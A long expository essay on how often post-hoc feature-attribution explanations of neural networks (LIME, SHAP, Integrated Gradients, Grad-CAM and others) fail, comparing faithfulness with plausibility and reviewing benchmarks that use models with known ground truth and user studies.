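# How often post-hoc explanations of neural networks fail, and what user studies should do about it

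## Local explanation methods and what it means for one to fail

A neural network is a function whose parameters, often millions or more, come from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. It can grade reviews or recognize animals with high accuracy, but nobody can tell from its parameters why it made a particular decision. Explainable AI (XAI) research tries to explain such decisions. Some XAI researchers build models simple enough to read directly, while others run a separate procedure on a trained model without changing it. The output of this procedure is called a post-hoc explanation, and it is local if it concerns a single decision on a single input.

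A local explanation is usually an attribution, which scores each input feature (a word, a pixel, a table column) for its part in the decision. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, asked 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project that involved explanations. Of these, 70.6% had used feature attribution, and together they named 16 techniques for it. This variety matters when counting failures, because two techniques can give different scores for the same decision without either malfunctioning.

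### How the methods produce their scores

LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, needs no access to the inside of the model. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it to work from inputs and outputs alone. Take a review that a classifier labels positive. LIME makes thousands of altered copies of the review by deleting random subsets of its words, and runs every copy through the classifier. It then fits a linear formula to the results, giving more weight to copies that stay close to the original and allowing only a small number of words (ten, say) into the formula. The coefficients of those words are the explanation. In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model $g$ that minimizes

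$$\sum_{z'} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2+\Omega(g)$$

where $f$ is the classifier, $z$ is an altered copy, $z'$ is the same copy written as a row of ones and zeros (word present, word absent), $\pi_x(z)$ is the weight for closeness to the original $x$, and $\Omega$ is a penalty on complexity. For photographs the units are patches of similar neighbouring pixels, which LIME greys out.

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge two limits of this design. No list of patches can express why a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". And if the model is highly non-linear even close to the input, no linear fit is accurate there, so a faithful explanation of this form may not exist.

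SHAP borrows from cooperative game theory, where the Shapley value divides a payoff among players who earned it together. In the version that Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed, the players are features and the payoff is the model's output. The score of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

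Here $F$ is the set of all features, and $v(S)$ is the model's output when only the features in $S$ are present. The bracket is the change in output when feature $i$ is added to $S$. If features are added one at a time, the fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$. So the score is the average change in output from adding feature $i$, taken over all orders.

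Lundberg and Lee prove that, among explanations that are sums of per-feature scores, only the one that uses Shapley values meets three conditions. First, the scores and a base value add up to the model's output. Second, a feature missing from the input scores zero. Third, if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever other features are present, its score does not fall. LIME also sums per-feature scores, but it chooses its regression weights by rule of thumb, and the resulting scores break the first condition, the third, or both. Kernel SHAP, a widely used way of computing the scores, keeps LIME's regression but uses weights that recover the Shapley values.

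The uniqueness proof leaves open a large choice about how to treat a "missing" feature. Most networks cannot take an input with a feature left out, so a value has to be filled in. SHAP's definition uses the network's expected output given the features that are present. In practice, the software often fills in missing values as if the features were independent, which can produce a 20-year-old loan applicant with 30 years of employment. Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that this approach agrees with filling in values that fit the rest of the input only when the features are independent. Otherwise, the two approaches yield different Shapley values for the same decision.

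Gradient methods need access to the model's internals. A gradient measures how much the output would change if one input value changed very slightly. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan et al., 2013) used gradients to draw a saliency map, which highlights the pixels to which the score for a class is most sensitive. A plain gradient can miss a feature that the output depends on. For example, the output of the single-input network $f(x)=1-\max(0,\,1-x)$ rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, so the input gets no credit for an output that it alone produced.

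Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, use this example to motivate Integrated Gradients. Their method adds up the gradients along a straight line from a neutral baseline $x'$, such as a black image, to the actual input:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

With a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second half. The score is therefore 2 × ½ = 1, which equals the rise in the output. In general, the scores sum to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline.

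Grad-CAM produces the coarse, coloured heatmaps that often accompany image classifiers. It works on the last convolutional layer, a stack of small grids $A^k$ that each respond to some visual pattern and keep a rough record of where in the picture it occurred. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, take the gradient of the score for a class with respect to every cell of a grid and average these gradients into one weight $\alpha_k$ per grid. They then add up the weighted grids and set negative values to zero:

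$$L=\mathrm{ReLU}\Bigl(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Bigr)$$

The result for the networks VGG and AlexNet is a map of 14 by 14 cells, which the software stretches over the photograph. The map can locate the cat, but it is too coarse to show whether stripes or ears led to the label "tiger cat".

*Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) replaces the list of scores with an if-then rule. An anchor is a set of conditions that the input meets and that keeps the prediction the same with a probability of at least 0.95 when the rest of the input varies. For the sentence "This movie is not bad", the anchor is the pair "not" and "bad". The algorithm starts from an empty rule, adds one condition at a time, and tests each candidate on sampled variations of the sentence until a rule meets the threshold with high confidence. Among the rules that pass, it gives priority to those that apply to more inputs.

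Anchors were developed because LIME explanations are easy to misread. LIME gives the word "not" a positive score in a "not bad" review, and a reader could easily assume that the score also holds in a "not good" review, where it is wrong. An anchor has a stated scope and applies only to sentences that contain all of its words.

### Two correct answers to different questions

*Can I Trust the Explainer?* (Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues, 2019) uses a made-up sentiment model to show how much two correct explanations can differ. The model returns 0.9 if a review contains "very good". Otherwise, it returns 0.7 if the review contains "nice", 0.6 if it contains "good" but not "nice", and 0 if it contains neither.

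A model gives "The movie was good, it was actually nice" a score of 0.7, and only "good" and "nice" affect the score. The additive explanation averages each word's contribution over the two orders in which they can be added to a blank text. "Nice" raises the score from 0 to 0.7 if added first and from 0.6 to 0.7 if added after "good", so its average contribution is 0.4. "Good" adds 0.6 if it comes first and nothing if it comes after "nice", so its average contribution is 0.3. The two contributions sum to the model's output, as they should.

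A selective explanation is a small set of features that would lead to the same or almost the same output on its own. Here that set is just "nice", because the model never reaches its rule for "good" when "nice" is in the sentence.

The score of 0.3 for "good" is wrong as an account of this one sentence, where "good" had no effect, but exactly right as an account of the model's behaviour averaged over cut-down versions of the sentence. LIME and SHAP are designed for the additive target, while Anchors and L2X, which learns to pick a fixed number of words per text, are designed for the selective one. Camburu and colleagues object to studies that compared L2X with LIME and SHAP as if all three had the same goal.

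The additive and selective explanations differ more on the other example, "The movie was nice, in fact, it was very good", which scores 0.9. The additive scores are 0.417 for "good", 0.367 for "nice" and 0.116 for "very", while the selective explanation is "very" and "good". The additive ranking therefore puts "nice", which played no part in this output, above "very", which the output depended on.

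A faithfulness test can favour either side. Suppose each explanation may highlight two words of that sentence, and an evaluator runs two common checks, one that keeps only the highlighted words and one that removes them. The toy model's rules determine the results of both checks.

| Highlighted words | Score with only these words kept | Score with these words removed |
|---|---|---|
| "very", "good" (selective answer) | 0.9 | 0.7 |
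| "good", "nice" (top two additive scores) | 0.7 | 0 |

The sufficiency check keeps only the highlighted words, and it favours the selective pair because the score stays at 0.9. The comprehensiveness check removes the highlighted words, and it favours the additive pair because the score then collapses, whereas removing "very good" leaves "nice" in the sentence and the score at 0.7. Such reversals also occur among the measures researchers apply to real models. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) treats them as a practical problem for developers and auditors, who have to decide which measure to trust.

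Even additive methods can disagree. Sundararajan and colleagues, who introduced Integrated Gradients, consider the function $\min(x_1,x_2)$ with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated Gradients gives all the credit for the output of 1 to $x_1$, because $x_1$ is the smaller value along the straight line from the baseline to the input. Shapley values give each input half the credit, because neither can raise the minimum by itself. Sundararajan and colleagues call preferring one result over the other "somewhat subjective".

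Sarpong and Commey conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions. They trace the differences between methods to five choices: what the absence of a feature means, what baseline the input is compared with, which path leads from one to the other, which altered copies of the input count as nearby, and what quantity the method passes back through the network's layers. Users rarely see these choices, so an explanation that looks false may correctly answer a different question from the one they had in mind. This is the main reason a bare claim that "the explanation was wrong" is hard to interpret.

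### Right, faithful and plausible

An explanation can be faithful to a model even when the model's prediction is wrong. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process. They distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. Their example is a text generator that learns from human-written explanations and then comments on another model's decisions. Its commentary will be convincing, but nothing in its training ties that commentary to what the other model did. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when the explanation has legal consequences.

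The distinction is easy to lose track of in practice, so it helps to apply it to cases where the answers differ.

Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier (a support vector machine, not a neural network) to distinguish newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity. It classified 94% of held-out posts correctly. LIME's explanation of one prediction listed the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers. These are implausible reasons for calling a text atheist, but "Posting" occurs in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those are in the atheism class, so a model could use it to predict the class. On web pages from outside the newsgroups, the classifier's accuracy dropped to 57.3%, while a version trained on cleaned data reached 69.0%. The explanation succeeded despite being implausible, because it exposed a defect that the held-out accuracy had hidden.

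In their experiment with wolves and huskies, the classifier again relied on an absurd reason, but this time its prediction was also wrong. They deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. When it labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf, the explanation pointed to the snow. The explanation succeeded here too, and the evidence is stronger than in the newsgroup case. On 60 further photographs, the classifier had answered "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, which anyone could confirm without LIME. Of 27 graduate students, 10 trusted the classifier before they saw explanations and 3 did afterwards.

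Google's Inception network labelled a picture of an acoustic guitar "electric guitar", with a probability of 0.32 against 0.24 for the correct label, and LIME highlighted the fretboard. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that such an explanation increases trust even though the label is wrong, because the network's mistake is reasonable. They may be right, but they offer no separate check that the network used the fretboard, so the reader's trust would be based only on the explanation's plausibility.

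Camburu and colleagues report the reverse of the newsgroup case. They studied a network that rates beers from written reviews and whose design let them prove that certain words had no effect on its output. In one review, the word that clearly moved the rating for palate was "gorgeous". LIME and SHAP both ranked "mouthfeel" and "lacing" highest, although neither word had any effect. L2X also listed both among its most important words and left "gorgeous" out of its first 13. Anyone judging by common sense would accept "mouthfeel" as a reason for a palate rating and would probably reject "gorgeous". All three explanations would therefore have passed an inspection by eye, but they failed, whether or not the rating was accurate.

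Researchers still often judge explanations by eye. In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 44.1% of respondents evaluated their explanations by comparing them with expert knowledge, which tests plausibility, and 23.5% either did not evaluate faithfulness or assumed it. Research from 2026 gives no reason to think that plausibility can stand in for faithfulness. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) found that image models whose explanations became more plausible did not necessarily rely less on shortcuts such as the snow. The temptation to rely on plausibility is even greater with language models. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that an explanation can be fluent and persuasive while missing the computations that led to the output.

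*Why do explanations fail?* (Bove, Laugel and colleagues, 2024) divides failures into those on the system's side and those on the user's side. System-side failures include misleading explanations, where the prediction is inaccurate or the explanation is unfaithful, and contradictory ones, where parts of an explanation conflict, similar inputs get dissimilar explanations, or several methods disagree. User-side failures include explanations in a format the user did not need, explanations that clash with what an expert already knows, and sound explanations that a user misreads because of a cognitive bias. If a doctor wants to know what would have changed a diagnosis but gets a list of feature scores, the explanation has failed on the user's side even if every score is correct.

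The typology helps separate software faults from reading faults, but it is a poor basis for counting explanation failures, for two reasons. First, it counts a wrong prediction as an explanation failure, so the snow explanation would count against LIME even though it did what an explanation is meant to do. Second, it treats methods with a closed formula, such as gradient-based ones, as faithful by design. A gradient is faithful to its own definition, but in the flat network above it is zero for the only feature that mattered. A reader who takes the map to show what mattered will therefore draw a false conclusion, even though the calculation is correct. Deng, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Attribution Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, cite a proof that two other methods with fixed rules, Deconvolution and Guided Backpropagation, recover the input image and do not reflect the network's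 decision.

### The parts of a failure rate

A failure rate is the share of explanations in a given set that fail a given test. It means little unless the reader knows the test, the set and the unit of counting.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines an attribution as faithful relative to a model, a family of interventions (ways of altering the input or the model's internal state) and a tolerance. The attribution's scores must predict the effects of those interventions to within the tolerance, and the interventions must be of a kind that the model's training covered. The training requirement addresses an old problem. If blanking out pixels produces a picture unlike anything in the training data, the model's output score may drop merely because the picture is strange. Sundararajan and colleagues reported that they could not think of an empirical test that would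 separate artefacts of altered data from faults in the model or the attribution method.

The failure rate also depends on how strictly failure is defined. Camburu and colleagues count an explanation as failed if its top-ranked word had no effect on the output. Their stricter count also includes every explanation that ranks some word without effect above a clearly relevant one. For the same explanations of beer aroma reviews, LIME's failure rate is 14.79% on the top-word count and 32.08% on the stricter one.

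Readers most easily overlook the unit, which in the beer study is one explanation. Other studies evaluate a whole pairing of method, model and dataset, usually by averaging over many inputs. Suppose a study tries four methods on five combinations of model and dataset and finds that 6 of the 20 pairings do no better than randomly chosen features. The resulting 30% failure rate for pairings doesn't estimate how many individual explanations are wrong, because a pairing can do well on average with many bad explanations, or poorly with some good ones. Estimating how often a user will meet a false explanation requires a count by explanation.

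Failure rates that come with guarantees tend to cover fewer inputs. Camburu and colleagues discarded 72% of the aroma reviews to be certain which words had no effect in the rest. They then discarded 58% of the remainder because no single word moved the rating far enough to count as clearly relevant. Their failure rates therefore cover only about 12% of the reviews. Even among those, the true share of faulty explanations may be higher, because the rates include only errors that the study could prove.

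## Error rates on models whose workings are known

To count false explanations directly, researchers need to know what a model used, independently of any explanation method. Nobody knows this for an ordinary trained network, so evaluators have often guessed. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (Camburu, 2020) describes a test that assumed a network choosing between a singular and a plural verb must rely on the subject of the sentence. If the network had learned to use another cue instead, the test penalized explanations that correctly identified that cue.

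When a model's workings are known, researchers can check whether it used the features that an explanation scores highly. They have obtained such ground truth by training a network that discards words before it predicts, setting a network's weights by hand, using models that are sums of separate terms, and planting a signal in the training data that the model must use. All of these methods sacrifice realism. Setting weights by hand gives the most certainty but produces the networks least like those in real use.

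### A network that discards words

Camburu and colleagues worked with the beer-rating network mentioned earlier, a design that Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola published in 2016. Its generator selects words from the whole review, and its encoder predicts a rating between 0 and 1 from those words alone. The two parts are trained together on the final ratings, without labels for which words to keep, and with one penalty for keeping many words and another for keeping scattered ones. Camburu and colleagues trained three such networks, one each for appearance, aroma and palate, on about 100,000 reviews.

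A discarded word can still affect the rating, because the generator has read it and may pass information about it to the encoder through its choice of which words to keep. Camburu and colleagues call this a handshake. Suppose the generator keeps only "very" whenever it meets "very good", and the encoder has learned to output a rating of 1 when it receives "very". Then "good" affected the rating, although the encoder never received it.

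To rule this out, they fed the kept words back into the whole network as if they were a complete review. If the generator keeps all of them again, the encoder receives the same words as before and returns the same rating. With $S(x)$ for the words kept from review $x$, and $f$ for the network,

$$S(S(x))=S(x)\;\Rightarrow\; f(S(x))=f(x)$$

so deleting all the discarded words at once leaves the rating where it was. The handshake above fails the check. Given only "very", that generator keeps nothing, and the network falls back on a neutral rating. Camburu and colleagues dropped every review that failed.

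Passing the check does not quite prove that each discarded word had no influence on the rating. Camburu points out in the thesis that two discarded words could cancel each other out, one pushing the rating up and the other down. A discarded word could also have sustained the rating if the kept words had been missing.

Not all kept words are relevant either, since the penalty on scattered choices can lead the generator to keep a "the" just to join up a phrase. So Camburu and colleagues removed kept words from the encoder's input one at a time, and called a word clearly relevant if removing it changed the rating by at least 0.1, the step size of reviewers' own ratings on this scale. Few words met this strict threshold. The surviving reviews had on average between 1.16 and 1.33 clearly relevant words, and more than 120 discarded words.

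The table gives the failure rates for all three aspects, on the top-word count and on the stricter count of any misranked word.

| Aspect and type of failure | LIME | SHAP | L2X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance, top word had no effect | 4.24% | 4.74% | 6.58% |
| Appearance, any such word above a relevant one | 24.39% | 16.81% | 28.85% |
| Aroma, top word had no effect | 14.79% | 4.24% | 12.95% |
| Aroma, any such word above a relevant one | 32.08% | 13.53% | 31.61% |
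| Palate, top word had no effect | 2.92% | 2.65% | 12.77% |
| Palate, any such word above a relevant one | 13.93% | 9.20% | 29.83% |

Camburu and colleagues give no random baseline, but their word counts allow a rough estimate. A random ranking would put a discarded word first in close to nine reviews out of ten and misrank at least one word in nearly all of them. All three methods do far better, but someone who read only the first word of LIME's explanations for aroma would still be misled in about one review in seven.

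LIME and SHAP also differ in the size of their mistakes. Camburu and colleagues report the average number of discarded words ranked above a relevant one. Dividing this average by the share of reviews with any such mistake gives about 40 words per failed aroma explanation for LIME and about 6 for SHAP. Their average of 9.25 for SHAP on palate cannot be right. Only 9.20% of those reviews contained any misranked word, so an average of 9.25 would require a standard deviation of at least 29, but the paper reports 9.70.

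### How far the beer figures carry

The two filters left 22.5% of the appearance reviews, 11.8% of the aroma reviews and 20.4% of the palate reviews, still about 44,600 in total. The handshake check was probably stricter than necessary. Camburu noticed that when the generator changed its selection on the second pass, the rating often barely moved, so many of the dropped reviews may have been usable. The 0.1 threshold keeps reviews in which a single word swings the rating. These ought to be easier to explain than reviews in which the rating rests on many small contributions. If so, the error rates would be higher on the reviews that Camburu and colleagues left out, but they could not test this.

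A more serious objection is that the test scores LIME and SHAP against the selective target, although both methods are designed to estimate the additive one. A redundant word can therefore correctly receive a high additive score and still count as an error in this test.

Camburu and colleagues acknowledge that the test does not directly target LIME and SHAP. They included both because they were popular and other researchers were already comparing them with L2X. They also note that LIME and SHAP beat L2X on most measures, although only L2X is designed for the selective target. Camburu suggests in the thesis that the networks may have kept most of the spare words, or that the reviews contained few. In either case, the test would be fair to both kinds of method. Another possible explanation is that L2X was at a disadvantage because it must be given the number of important words in advance. Camburu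 and colleagues set this number to 23, 18 and 13 for the three aspects, the average numbers of words that human annotators had highlighted, but the networks kept fewer.

The second explanation undercuts the first, because if L2X did badly due to its settings, its result is no evidence that the test is fair to LIME and SHAP. The thesis proposes a check that would help, which is to run the discarded words through the network on their own and see whether the rating departs from the neutral one. If it does, the discarded words include a spare word. Camburu left this check for future work, and states that "error" in these results means only an error from the selective point of view.

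The objection probably applies more to the stricter count than to the top-word count. A word the rating didn't depend on can spoil the ranking if its additive score is high enough to place it above one clearly relevant word, as happened with "nice" in the toy film review. To rank first, it would have to score higher on average than every word the rating did depend on. The top-word figures, roughly 3% to 15%, are therefore the sounder part of the result.

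### Additive methods on additive models

One remedy is to test additive methods on models that really are sums. Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, used models of the form

$$F(x)=\sum_j f_j(x_{D_j})$$

where each term $f_j$ depends on a small group of features $D_j$. An example is $x_1+e^{x_4}+\log(x_1x_4)+x_4/x_1$. The true contribution of a term is simply its value. A term that mixes two features has no counterpart in a list of single-feature scores, so Carmichael and Scheirer add up the explainer's scores for the features involved and compare the total with the total of the matching terms.

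Researchers ran five explainers on 2,000 randomly generated formulas. For all five, the gap between explanation and truth grew with the number of features, the number of interactions and the number of features in each interaction. The researchers then fitted additive models, some of them neural networks, to real data on house prices, reoffending and credit applications. They measured error as cosine distance, which is 0 if two lists of scores point in the same direction and 1 if they have nothing in common. SHAP's distance never exceeded 0.003 on these datasets, while LIME's ranged from 0.062 to 0.949. On images of handwritten digits, SHAP's distance was 0.049 and LIME's was 0.253. A distance of 0.7 does not mean that 70% of the explanations were wrong.

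SHAP's near-perfect result follows largely from the mathematics. The Shapley values of a sum are the sums of the Shapley values of its terms, and the scores from each term add up to that term's value minus its average. Carmichael and Scheirer add the average back before they compare the two. Exact Shapley values, with missing features filled in as if they were independent, would therefore show no error on any model in this test. For SHAP, the test measures how closely the software approximates those values. SHAPR, a variant that takes correlations between features into account, did worse than plain SHAP (0.111 and 0.209 on the house-price models, against 0.001 for both), which surprised Carmichael and Scheirer. This may be because SHAPR moves credit between correlated features, so it no longer recovers the separate terms.

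LIME has no such protection, and its errors here are harder to excuse than in the beer study because it was built for this kind of target. Users also cannot rely on checking whether an explainer's scores add up to the model's prediction, because the rank correlation between passing that check and having the right scores ranged from 0.2 to 1 across the real datasets.

Carmichael and Scheirer conclude that an explainer that does poorly on these simple models should not be expected to do well on ordinary networks, which contain more interactions. That seems right, but SHAP's success here does not show that it is reliable elsewhere.

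### Networks with hand-set weights

A network may not learn to use the features that a dataset's designers intended. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on images whose labels were meant to depend on objects both in the centre and at the edge. The network reached 100% accuracy using only the objects at the edge. An evaluator who treated the dataset's design as ground truth would have penalised every explanation that correctly left out the centre.

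Zhang and colleagues therefore wrote the weights themselves. Their main network has 17 layers and 675,033 parameters, and it counts pixels. Each image contains patches of different colours on a uniform background, and the correct answer is the patch colour that covers the most pixels. To recognize a colour, the network needs to recognize a whole number $N$, which it can do with nothing but subtraction and ReLU, the operation that sets negative values to zero:

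$$I_{>i}(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(\mathrm{ReLU}(x-i)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x-i-1)\bigr)$$

$$I_N(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(I_{>N-1}(x)-I_{>N}(x)\bigr)$$

For whole numbers, the first expression is 1 if $x$ is greater than $i$ and 0 otherwise, so the second is 1 only if $x$ equals $N$. The network has one such detector for each of a pixel's red, green and blue values, and combines them as $\mathrm{ReLU}(I_R+I_G+I_B-2)$, which is 1 only if all three match. Later layers add up the matches, so every patch pixel raises its own colour's score and lowers the scores of the other patch colours.

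Zhang and colleagues grade each map by its F1 score, a number between 0 and 1 that combines precision (how much of the attribution falls on pixels that matter) and recall (how fully the map covers those pixels). A method passes if it scores at least 0.5.

| Method and setting | Result at 0.5 |
|---|---|
| DeepSHAP, ignoring plus and minus signs | Pass |
| DeepSHAP, positive or negative scores taken separately | Fail |
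| LIME, Felzenszwalb segmentation | Fail |
| LIME, Quickshift segmentation | Pass, but fails at 0.6 |
| LIME, SAM segmentation | Pass, also at 0.6 |
| Integrated Gradients or Occlusion, black baseline | Fail |
| Integrated Gradients or Occlusion, true background as baseline | Pass |
| Grad-CAM, positive contributions only | Pass |

DeepSHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks, found the right pixels but often gave neighbouring pixels of the same colour scores with opposite signs. LIME's result depended on the algorithm used beforehand to cut the picture into patches. The effect of the baseline on Integrated Gradients is more troubling, because the two baselines look almost the same. The true background has the colour value (20, 20, 20) on a scale that runs to 255, and black is (0, 0, 0). With the true background as baseline, the factor $x_i-x'_i$ in the Integrated Gradients formula is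 zero for every background pixel, so none of them can receive a score, but with black as baseline the factor is 20, and pixels that played no part can receive credit. An ordinary photograph has no true background value to use as the baseline.

The test is one-sided, as Zhang and colleagues state. A failure on one network disproves the claim that a method is faithful on all models of that kind, but a pass shows very little. Nobody would train a network like this one, and the 0.5 threshold is a convention.

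In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) hand-build networks that each do one thing, much as a unit test checks a single function. One network computes a weighted sum, and others compute logical rules. In another, some features switch off the effect of others, just as a normal temperature should stop being reassuring if the patient has recently taken a fever-reducing drug. The table gives the mean squared error of the scores for some of these networks. "Shapley sampling" estimates Shapley values by trying random orders of features.

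| What the network computes | Integrated Gradients | LIME (plain linear fit) | Kernel SHAP | Shapley sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Features that cancel others | 0.175 | 0.179 | 0.470 | 0.055 |
| Features that change the weight of others | 0.000 | 0.099 | 0.128 | 0.073 |
| Logical OR | 0.000 | 0.064 | 0.352 | 0.010 |

All four methods are exact on the weighted sum and differ on everything else. Lee and colleagues set the correct scores by replacing inputs with a reference value, usually zero, which suits some methods better than others, so part of the error comes from a difference in definition. But Kernel SHAP and Shapley sampling estimate the same quantity, so the gap between 0.470 and 0.055 points to poor estimation. A bad Kernel SHAP explanation may therefore result from too crude a calculation, even if the definition is sound.

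Explanations can also fail because of errors in the code. DeepLIFT, a method that traces changes in the output back through the layers, showed an error of 62.9 on a network where it should have had none. Lee and colleagues traced the problem to Captum, a widely used library, which applied a normalization step to the wrong layer. Correcting this reduced the error to zero. Anyone who had used the default settings would have received false explanations.

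*XAI-Units* also includes a language model, which most of this literature does not. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, to answer with one fixed token whenever a trigger word appeared in the prompt. The ideal score is 1, with all the attribution on the trigger word. On the version that responded most reliably, deleting one word at a time scored 1.000, Shapley sampling 0.669, LIME 0.367, Kernel SHAP 0.135 and Integrated Gradients 0.040. The perfect score means little, because one would define the trigger's effect by deleting it. Integrated Gradients plausibly scored low because it moves along a straight line from baseline to input, and the points between two words don't correspond to any word. On a less reliable version of the model, no method scored above 0.08. The model was fine-tuned rather than hand-built, so some of these low scores may reflect its behaviour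 rather than errors in the methods.

The newest benchmark of this type comes from researchers in Groningen, Twente and Delft, who presented it in August 2026. Brandt, Strisciuglio and colleagues (2027), in *BEAM*, object to earlier protocols for relying on guessed ground truth, and construct synthetic image classifiers, both convolutional networks and vision transformers, whose exact pixel contributions they know. They report four weaknesses in widely used attribution methods:

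- The methods explain positively and negatively contributing pixels with unequal fidelity.
- They highlight every instance of a concept in the picture, even if only some instances affected the output.
- They explain non-linear relationships between input and output incorrectly.
- They do not explain that an image belongs to a class because something is absent.

The first of these recalls DeepSHAP's trouble with signs in *AttributionLab*. The last had already turned up in trained networks.

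### Signals planted in the training data

Tests on hand-built networks don't show whether the same errors occur in networks that have learned from data. As a compromise, researchers can plant signals in the data and train a network normally, which lets them control what it could learn. An early example, *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang, 2019), found that some methods were more likely than others to give high scores to features that mattered less.

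It is difficult to be sure that a network used the planted signal. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) criticize earlier benchmarks, including Yang's, because a network could have reached high accuracy without the signal. To remove the competing information, they collected photographs of easily confused bird species and reassigned the labels at random. They then chose one of the two new labels and altered every image that had it, for instance by adding a watermark, blurring part of the image or shifting its hue. The birds no longer predict the label, so a network that ignores the alteration has an expected accuracy of 50%. With 200 test images, the chance of reaching 95% by luck is less than one in $10^{43}$. Of the 100 networks that Zhou and colleagues trained, 70 exceeded 95%, so these must have used the alteration.

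Nearly all the attribution should then fall inside the altered region. SHAP came closest of the five methods tested (the others were LIME, Grad-CAM and two gradient methods), placing 69% there on average, in regions that covered 40% of the image. Random scores would have placed 40% there. Results depended heavily on the kind of alteration, and all the methods had trouble with less visible alterations, which people most need help finding. The maps also often marked the watermark when it was present but failed to mark where it would have been when it was missing, even though its absence was the network's only reason for choosing the other label.

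Zhou and colleagues repeated the exercise on beer reviews. They gave the reviews random labels, changed every article to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative, and trained a network with attention, a mechanism that weights the words as it combines them. Many researchers read these weights as an explanation, although they are part of the model and don't come from a post-hoc method. Because the labels were random, the network could only reach its accuracy of over 97% by using the articles. The articles made up 7.9% of the words but received only 8.6% of the attention.

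They also tested the generator-and-encoder design from Camburu's experiment. When all the articles carried the signal, the generator picked them out almost perfectly. When only half of them did, it often kept the uninformative articles too, especially when trained with the original procedure. This supports Camburu and colleagues' decision not to treat every kept word as relevant.

The later tests confirm the beer study's finding that widely used methods give credit to features a model did not use. This happens in images and tables as well as text, and the result varies with the model, the settings and the software library. The tests do not confirm the beer study's error rates, because none of their measures converts into a percentage of explanations that put an irrelevant feature first. Carmichael and Scheirer measure distances, Zhang and colleagues pass or fail whole methods, Lee and colleagues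 average squared errors, and Zhou and colleagues measure shares of attribution. SHAP's lead over LIME holds on additive models and on the bird photographs, but Kernel SHAP did worse than LIME on several of the *XAI-Units* networks. The range of 3% to 15% therefore still rests on one network design and one collection of reviews, and none of these studies gives a comparable figure for the large language models of 2026.

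### When the user does not know what to look for

In all these tests, the evaluator knows where the signal is, but a user checking whether a model has learned something absurd usually does not. Two studies led by Julius Adebayo show how much this difference matters.

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) trained a network to tell birds from dogs, using images in which every bird appeared against the sky and every dog in a bamboo forest. When shown backgrounds with no animal, the network chose the animal paired with that background 97% of the time. The researchers then compared the maps from 15 attribution methods with an ideal mask that covered only the background. They used a measure of visual similarity that is near 0 for unrelated pictures and 1 for identical ones. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70. Against a second, relaxed mask,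 all 15 scored between 0.78 and 0.98, and the researchers conclude that the methods detect the background.

The relaxed mask inflates the methods' scores, because it incorporates each method's own map of the empty background. VarGrad, a variant of the gradient map, scored 0.98 against the relaxed mask and 0.075 against the ideal one. Zhou and colleagues found that a network they trained on the same data also did well on the animals alone, so it may not have relied only on the background.

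Adebayo and colleagues then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling animal classifiers. They saw dog photographs with predictions and attribution maps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend each model for sale. The median rating for a sound model was 4 with plain gradients, 4 with SmoothGrad (gradients averaged over noisy copies of the image) and 3 with Integrated Gradients. For the model that relied on backgrounds, the medians were 2, 2 and 3. Most participants noticed that the maps highlighted the wrong part of the image, but some still recommended the model.

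Participants rejected other defective models much more firmly, but not because of the maps. One model was trained on data with 10% of the labels wrong. For a mislabelled training image, its maps were hard to tell apart from those of a model trained with the correct label, with similarities of 0.73 to 0.99. Participants gave the model median ratings of 1, 2 and 1 because they could see that its predictions were wrong. Adebayo and colleagues concede that this may depend on the task. People can often recognize a dog breed themselves, and might rely more on explanations in an unfamiliar field.

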